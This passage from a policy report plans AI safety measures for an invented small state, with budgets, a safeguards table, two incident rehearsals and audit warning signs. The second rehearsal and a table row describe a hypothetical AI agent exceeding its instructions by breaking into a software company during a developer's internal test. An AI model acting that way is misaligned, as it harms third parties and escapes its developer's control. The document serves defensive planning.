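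Larger members will also have interests of their own. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help these states work together. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, with the United States and China on board, but New Zealand is not a G20 member. Britain has the best testers to offer, but it will not want to risk its early access to American models on behalf of others.

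Regional groups give the smallest states more say but less money. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a common declaration on AI and a proposed $60 billion fund. Okolo and Raji recommend similar cooperation in the Pacific, where most governments are still working on basic digital services. Fiji plans a national AI framework by 2027. If New Zealand wants its neighbours to join a common testing or buying scheme, it should include them before the terms are settled and pay for their officials to attend.

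## A worked plan for a state of five million people

A government with only fifteen specialists to hire cannot build every safeguard at once. The plan below is for an invented state, and a real government should replace these assumptions with its own figures:

- The state has five million people and an economy the size of New Zealand's. It is outside the EU, so the AI Office does not supervise developers on its behalf.
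- It has privacy, consumer and computer-crime laws but no AI statute.
- Its central bank supervises the banks and can issue guidance.
- Its cyber agency has 45 staff and answers the phone at night.
- It has twenty hospital networks, which share one supplier of patient records.
- It can fill fifteen new posts within two years, at €150,000 a year each, and spend €7 million a year in total.
- A short bill takes about six months to draft and nine to pass.
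- No other government has promised it anything.

### The order of work

| Months | Work | What it needs | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Advertise the first eight posts. Exchange night-time phone numbers with foreign cyber agencies and test institutes | A budget and some phone calls | Hiring is slow, and most later steps depend on it |
| 1–6 | List critical services, scan internet-facing systems daily, repair the worst flaws and give every hospital an offline backup | Existing powers and the owners' consent | It helps whichever model an attacker uses |
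| 2–4 | Send banks a list of security duties with deadlines | The central bank's existing powers | Banks have the money and staff to start at once |
| 3–6 | Open an incident desk in the cyber agency. Ask developers for voluntary reports and copies of their EU filings | Existing powers | Refusals show the drafters what the law must compel |
| 3–12 | Put notice, testing and exit terms into government AI contracts | Purchasing rules | A contract signed without them may run for years |
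| 4–18 | Draft and pass a short statute, and prepare its detailed rules | Parliament | Only a statute can bind a foreign developer |
| 12–24 | Run published tests on open-weight models | Three testers | They need no developer's permission and can learn from mistakes offline |
| 18 | Start the reporting and document duties and the power to make temporary orders | The statute | They need few staff, and developers already write similar documents |
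| 18–30 | Join shared tests, agree secrecy terms with the EU and set common buying terms | Partners | The state now has findings to offer and a law that protects other people's secrets |
| 30–36 | Start the release gate, for cyber abilities only | The statute, the testers and a failing score | People who have run the tests can set a sensible score |

New Zealand's recent experience supports starting with repairs. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with three "highly significant" incidents in early 2026, the first since the 2021/22 financial year. Basic measures such as a second login step could have helped defend against them, according to the NCSC's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026).

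The cyber agency will need new people for the AI work because its existing staff are busy. *New Zealand cyber incidents needing specialist support rise* (Tarre, 2026) reports that New Zealand's cyber security centre picked out 92 incidents for specialist help in the second quarter of 2026, about one a day. Some of the new people will leave. The GCSB, the intelligence agency that includes the centre, had unplanned turnover of 10.9 percent in 2024/25. At that rate, a team of fifteen would lose about five people in three years, so every job needs a second person who can do it.

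Before anyone drafts the statute, officials should work out what existing law covers. New Zealand chose to rely on its existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law, but its Privacy Commissioner said in a comment printed in MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025) that the Commissioner had not yet seen any analysis of where those laws worked and where they had gaps. A government that does the same could still take every step in the table that doesn't need a statute, but it would receive reports only from developers that chose to send them.

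The invented state may need fifteen months for even a short bill because it has no EU text to build on. Ireland published its AI bill in June 2026 and the president signed it on 21 July without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), but the Irish act fills in the national details of an EU law that already applied. Finland had the same job and took longer. Its bill reached parliament in May 2025 for a planned start that August, and a committee then recommended January 2026 instead. Parliament of Finland's *Betänkande EkUB 18/2025 rd* (2025) also records that the constitutional committee found the section on fines too complicated and unclear about the maximum. The invented state's lawyers would have to draft that section without an EU text, so they should write it first.

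One argument for passing the statute first is that parliament may care about AI for only a few weeks after an accident. The government can keep that option open by having a finished draft from month nine. It should not delay repairs to hospital networks while it waits.

### The budget

The best figures to scale from are those for Ireland, which has slightly more than five million people. In 2021 a minister told the Irish parliament that fifteen analysts or developers would cost €1,088,670 a year in starting salaries, before employer's costs (Oireachtas, 2021). The minister also reported a budget increase of €2.5 million for 2022, when the national cyber centre was growing from 25 to 45 staff. That is €125,000 for each new post, and adding a fifth for later pay rises gives the €150,000 assumed here.

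The €7 million total combines two Irish programmes. The cyber centre's budget rose by €5.6 million between 2021 and 2024, from €5.1 million to €10.7 million, according to figures given to the Oireachtas (2024). Ireland then set aside €1.4 million to establish a national AI office, as eolas Magazine reports. The cyber figures show no rise in 2022 despite the promised €2.5 million, so they probably leave out some pay, and the real increase may have been larger.

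| Item | Full budget | Half budget | What the cut removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defence team for hospitals, water and councils | 6 staff, €0.90m | 4 staff, €0.60m | Regular help for the smallest organisations |
| Testers | 3 staff, €0.45m | 1 staff, €0.15m | The state's own tests. One person reads foreign results |
| Incident desk | 2 staff, €0.30m | 1 staff, €0.15m | The search for patterns across reports |
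| Lawyers and regulators | 2 staff, €0.30m | 1 staff, €0.15m | The release gate |
| Bank supervisor | 1 staff, €0.15m | None | Specialist inspections. Existing supervisors check the deadlines |
| Biosecurity official | 1 staff, €0.15m | 1 staff, €0.15m | Nothing |
| Repairs and new equipment | €3.00m | €1.60m | Replacement of many old machines, which owners must disconnect instead |
| Backups and exercises | €0.60m | €0.50m | One of two national exercises a year |
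| Test runs | €0.25m | €0.05m | Large tests of new models |
| Machines for a fallback model | €0.50m | None | Immediate use of the stored weights |
| Joint work with partners | €0.20m | €0.10m | Most travel and translation |
| Emergency reserve | €0.20m | €0.05m | Outside experts for a second emergency |
| Total | 15 staff, €7.00m | 8 staff, €3.50m | |

These are costs for a full year with every post filled. The first two years would cost less, perhaps €3.5 million and €6 million, because staff would join gradually.

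The smaller budget keeps most of the funding for backups because a hospital without a working backup may lose its records for good. It still funds the biosecurity official because the post costs little and a foreign DNA supplier needs someone to call. Combined spending on testers and test runs falls from €0.70 million to €0.20 million because foreign institutes publish results that one skilled reader can use.

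The fallback machines are easy to cut because €0.5 million a year rents only about sixteen chips, just enough to hold a model like Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends 64 or more, which would cost about €2 million, over a quarter of the full budget. With sixteen, the cyber agency could run either a slow model for its own analysts or a smaller, faster one, and the hospitals would have no fallback.

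A larger agency can sometimes absorb a budget cut by trimming its overheads. The GCSB, which has about 600 staff, lost NZ$7.62 million from its baseline in 2024/25 and reported no significant effect on operations (GCSB, 2025). A group of fifteen has very little to trim, so the minister should choose in advance which work will stop if its funding is cut.

Even the full €7 million is modest. An Irish parliamentary committee heard that the cyber centre alone needed about €50 million a year to be on a par with Britain, according to RTÉ's *Cyber security agency 'under-resourced and over-tasked'*. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that evaluation and talent would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The plan shows what a small state could do with sums similar to those that small states have already spent.

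### What each safeguard does on each route

The table assumes that the government has completed all three years of work on the full budget.

| Route | Developer duties | Model tests | Incident reports | Access rules | Protected systems | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service misused inside the country | Delays: better filters take longer to get round | Reveals: testers find weak refusals, including in the local language | Reveals: only the developer sees the requests | Delays: identity checks stop some users, but others steal accounts | Limits the damage: backups work and DNA suppliers may refuse an order | Delays: a larger market can obtain stronger filters |
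| Model used from abroad | Does nothing unless the developer changes the model everywhere | Reveals: defenders learn which attacks to expect | Reveals: the developer may spot the campaign | Does nothing: the attacker's account is abroad | Limits the damage: separated networks slow the attacker | Reveals: the first country attacked can warn the others |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | Prevents some cases: the developer may fix a fault before release | Reveals common faults, but may miss rare ones | Reveals: near misses can come before harm | Limits the damage: an order stops local use, but not a test abroad | Limits the damage: narrow permissions confine the agent | Reveals: partners can connect similar reports |
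| Open weights | Does nothing after release: nobody can recall the copies | Reveals: anyone can test a downloaded model | Reveals little: only the victim can report | Delays: hosts can filter, but private users need no host | Limits the damage: recovery does not depend on the model | Delays: partners may persuade a developer to publish later |

The protected-systems column shows why repairs and backups take more than half of the full budget. The many cells marked "reveals" show why the state also needs people who can act on a warning. A test result or incident report does little good if it reaches a hospital where nobody is free to install a fix.

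### First rehearsal: a hospital and an open-weight model

Suppose a criminal gang has bought stolen passwords for all twenty hospital networks. In month 20 it runs an open-weight model on rented machines abroad and attacks every hospital on the same night. If each attack has a one in ten chance of success, the rate Kimi K3 achieved on a weakly defended test network, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. That test had only ten attempts, so the true chance could be anywhere from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent.

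| Hour | What happens | Where the plan stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Saturday 2 a.m. | The model logs in to one hospital through a supplier's account | The hospital requires a second login step from doctors but not from suppliers |
| 1 | The model searches the network and sets off an alarm, which wakes the cyber agency's duty officer | |
| 2 | The officer phones the hospital | The number on the list rings in an empty office |
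| 3 | The officer reaches the night manager and asks for the hospital's internet connection to be cut | The manager will not do it without the chief executive, who is asleep |
| 5 | The chief executive agrees. By now the gang has copied 40,000 patient records and locked the booking and laboratory systems | |
| 6 | Wards change to paper and ambulances go to the next hospital | That hospital uses the same supplier and has also disconnected its laboratory as a precaution |
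| 8 | The shared defence team phones the other hospitals and finds the supplier's account open at eleven of them | Three hospitals do not answer until Sunday |
| 12 | The incident desk traces the attack to a foreign cloud company and asks it to shut down the machines | The company wants an order from a court in its own country |
| 24 | The hospital starts to restore its systems from the offline copy | The login system must come back first, and the one engineer who knows it is on a plane |
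| 60 | Bookings and laboratory work resume | Nobody can recover the copied records from the gang |

The gang had four hours between the alarm and the disconnection. A mobile number and a signed agreement letting the duty officer disconnect a hospital might have cut that to half an hour, at almost no cost. The agreement should also name the equipment that must stay connected, so the officer does not cut off a ward's monitors.

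The delay at hour 12 is harder to fix. A police agreement with the cloud company's country might bring an answer in a day, but the gang would probably have moved by then.

The hospital was also partly lucky that the alarm went off. The models that Britain's cyber agency tested were easy to detect, and a stealthier one might have gone unnoticed until Monday. The hospital would then have depended almost entirely on its backup and on staff who had practised working on paper.

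### Second rehearsal: a report from a foreign developer

In month 22 an American developer discovers that three days earlier an agent in an internal test broke into a software company in a third country. The reporting duty has been in force for four months, so the developer has 24 hours to tell the incident desk.

| Hour | What happens | Where the plan stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Tuesday 11 p.m. | The report arrives. It names the software company but gives no technical details | |
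| 1 | The duty officer calls the developer's domestic representative to ask whether the agent is still running | The representative is a law firm that opens at nine |
| 4 | An engineer in California confirms that the agent has stopped and sends the addresses it used | The developer's lawyers hold back the software flaw because they fear a leak |
| 6 | The cyber agency looks for local customers of the software company | Banks keep lists of their suppliers, but ministries do not |
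| 11 | After 60 phone calls, the agency finds three customers, and they change their passwords | |
| 15 | One of them, the transport ministry, finds that the agent used its account two days ago | The ministry deletes its records after 48 hours, so it cannot tell what the agent read |
| 18 | The minister asks whether to suspend the developer's models | The agent's model is not on sale, and suspending the others would cut off hospitals that use them |
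| 22 | The incident desk asks the EU's AI Office what it knows | The two sides have not finished their secrecy agreement |
| 30 | The developer sends details of the flaw after the desk signs a confidentiality letter | The letter took a day to agree |
| 48 | The developer announces the break-in, and the government publishes advice | |
| 72 | A senior official keeps the file open, sets a date for the full report and asks for any earlier near misses | The state cannot inspect the developer's own records |

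Most of these delays are easy to remove. The law should require each report to include a direct line to an on-duty engineer. Ministries can list their suppliers and keep login records for a year. The government can agree on a standard confidentiality letter with each developer before there is anything to report.

Better preparation cannot remove the problem at hour 18, because the state's orders apply only to services in its own market. The minister can still demand an explanation and reconsider the developer's contracts later. A suspension that night would have hurt patients without making the agent any safer.

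The reporting duty gave the state two days' notice before the public announcement, and three organisations used that time to change their passwords before criminals could read about the flaw. In month 12, the state would probably have heard of the break-in at hour 48, along with everyone else, unless the developer had chosen to call.

### Signs that a safeguard exists only on paper

An auditor should test each safeguard as well as read its documents. Several signs of trouble are easy to check:

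- The incident desk has no reports. New Zealand's cyber centre receives about twelve a day from all sources, by Tarre's figures. An AI desk will get far fewer, but if developers have announced incidents abroad and none is in its log, something is wrong. The auditor can send a practice report at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the reply.
- A bad test result changed nothing. The auditor takes the year's three worst results and asks who received each one and what they did. If the testers can only publish a result, they are in the same position as almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined.
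- Approved posts are empty. When criminals attacked Ireland's health service in 2021, the national cyber centre had fewer than 30 staff, although it had had permission to hire more since 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Investment in national cybersecurity centre less than €14m over 10 years*. Two months after the attack began, the director's post was vacant, as RTÉ's *National Cyber Security Centre to get budget and staff boost* reported.
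- A new duty came with no money. Finland gave AI supervision to about ten existing authorities and planned to pay for it at first by moving existing funds. The authorities told parliament that they would struggle. Sweden proposed an extra SEK 1 million for its data protection authority, according to MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties*, which is less than the price of one specialist in this plan. The New Zealand Labour Party's *AI in New Zealand's Interests* promises an Office of AI "from existing resources", and an auditor should ask which work those people would stop doing.
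- The safeguard is still a plan. In February 2022 an official commission recommended a joint cyber defence command for Ireland, and the first new unit is due by January 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *€2.6m cyber defence facility expected to open in March next year*. The auditor should count only what would work tonight.
- One engineer appears in several emergency plans. The hospitals, the power grid and the incident desk may all be relying on the same person during the same attack.
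- Nobody has used the spare. A backup that staff have never restored may not work, and neither may a fallback model that has handled no real task in three months.
- The regulator has accepted every filing without a question. Developers sometimes leave things out, so a year without a single query probably means that nobody is reading.
- Every exercise went well. Both rehearsals above failed at several points, and an exercise that finds no faults was probably too easy.
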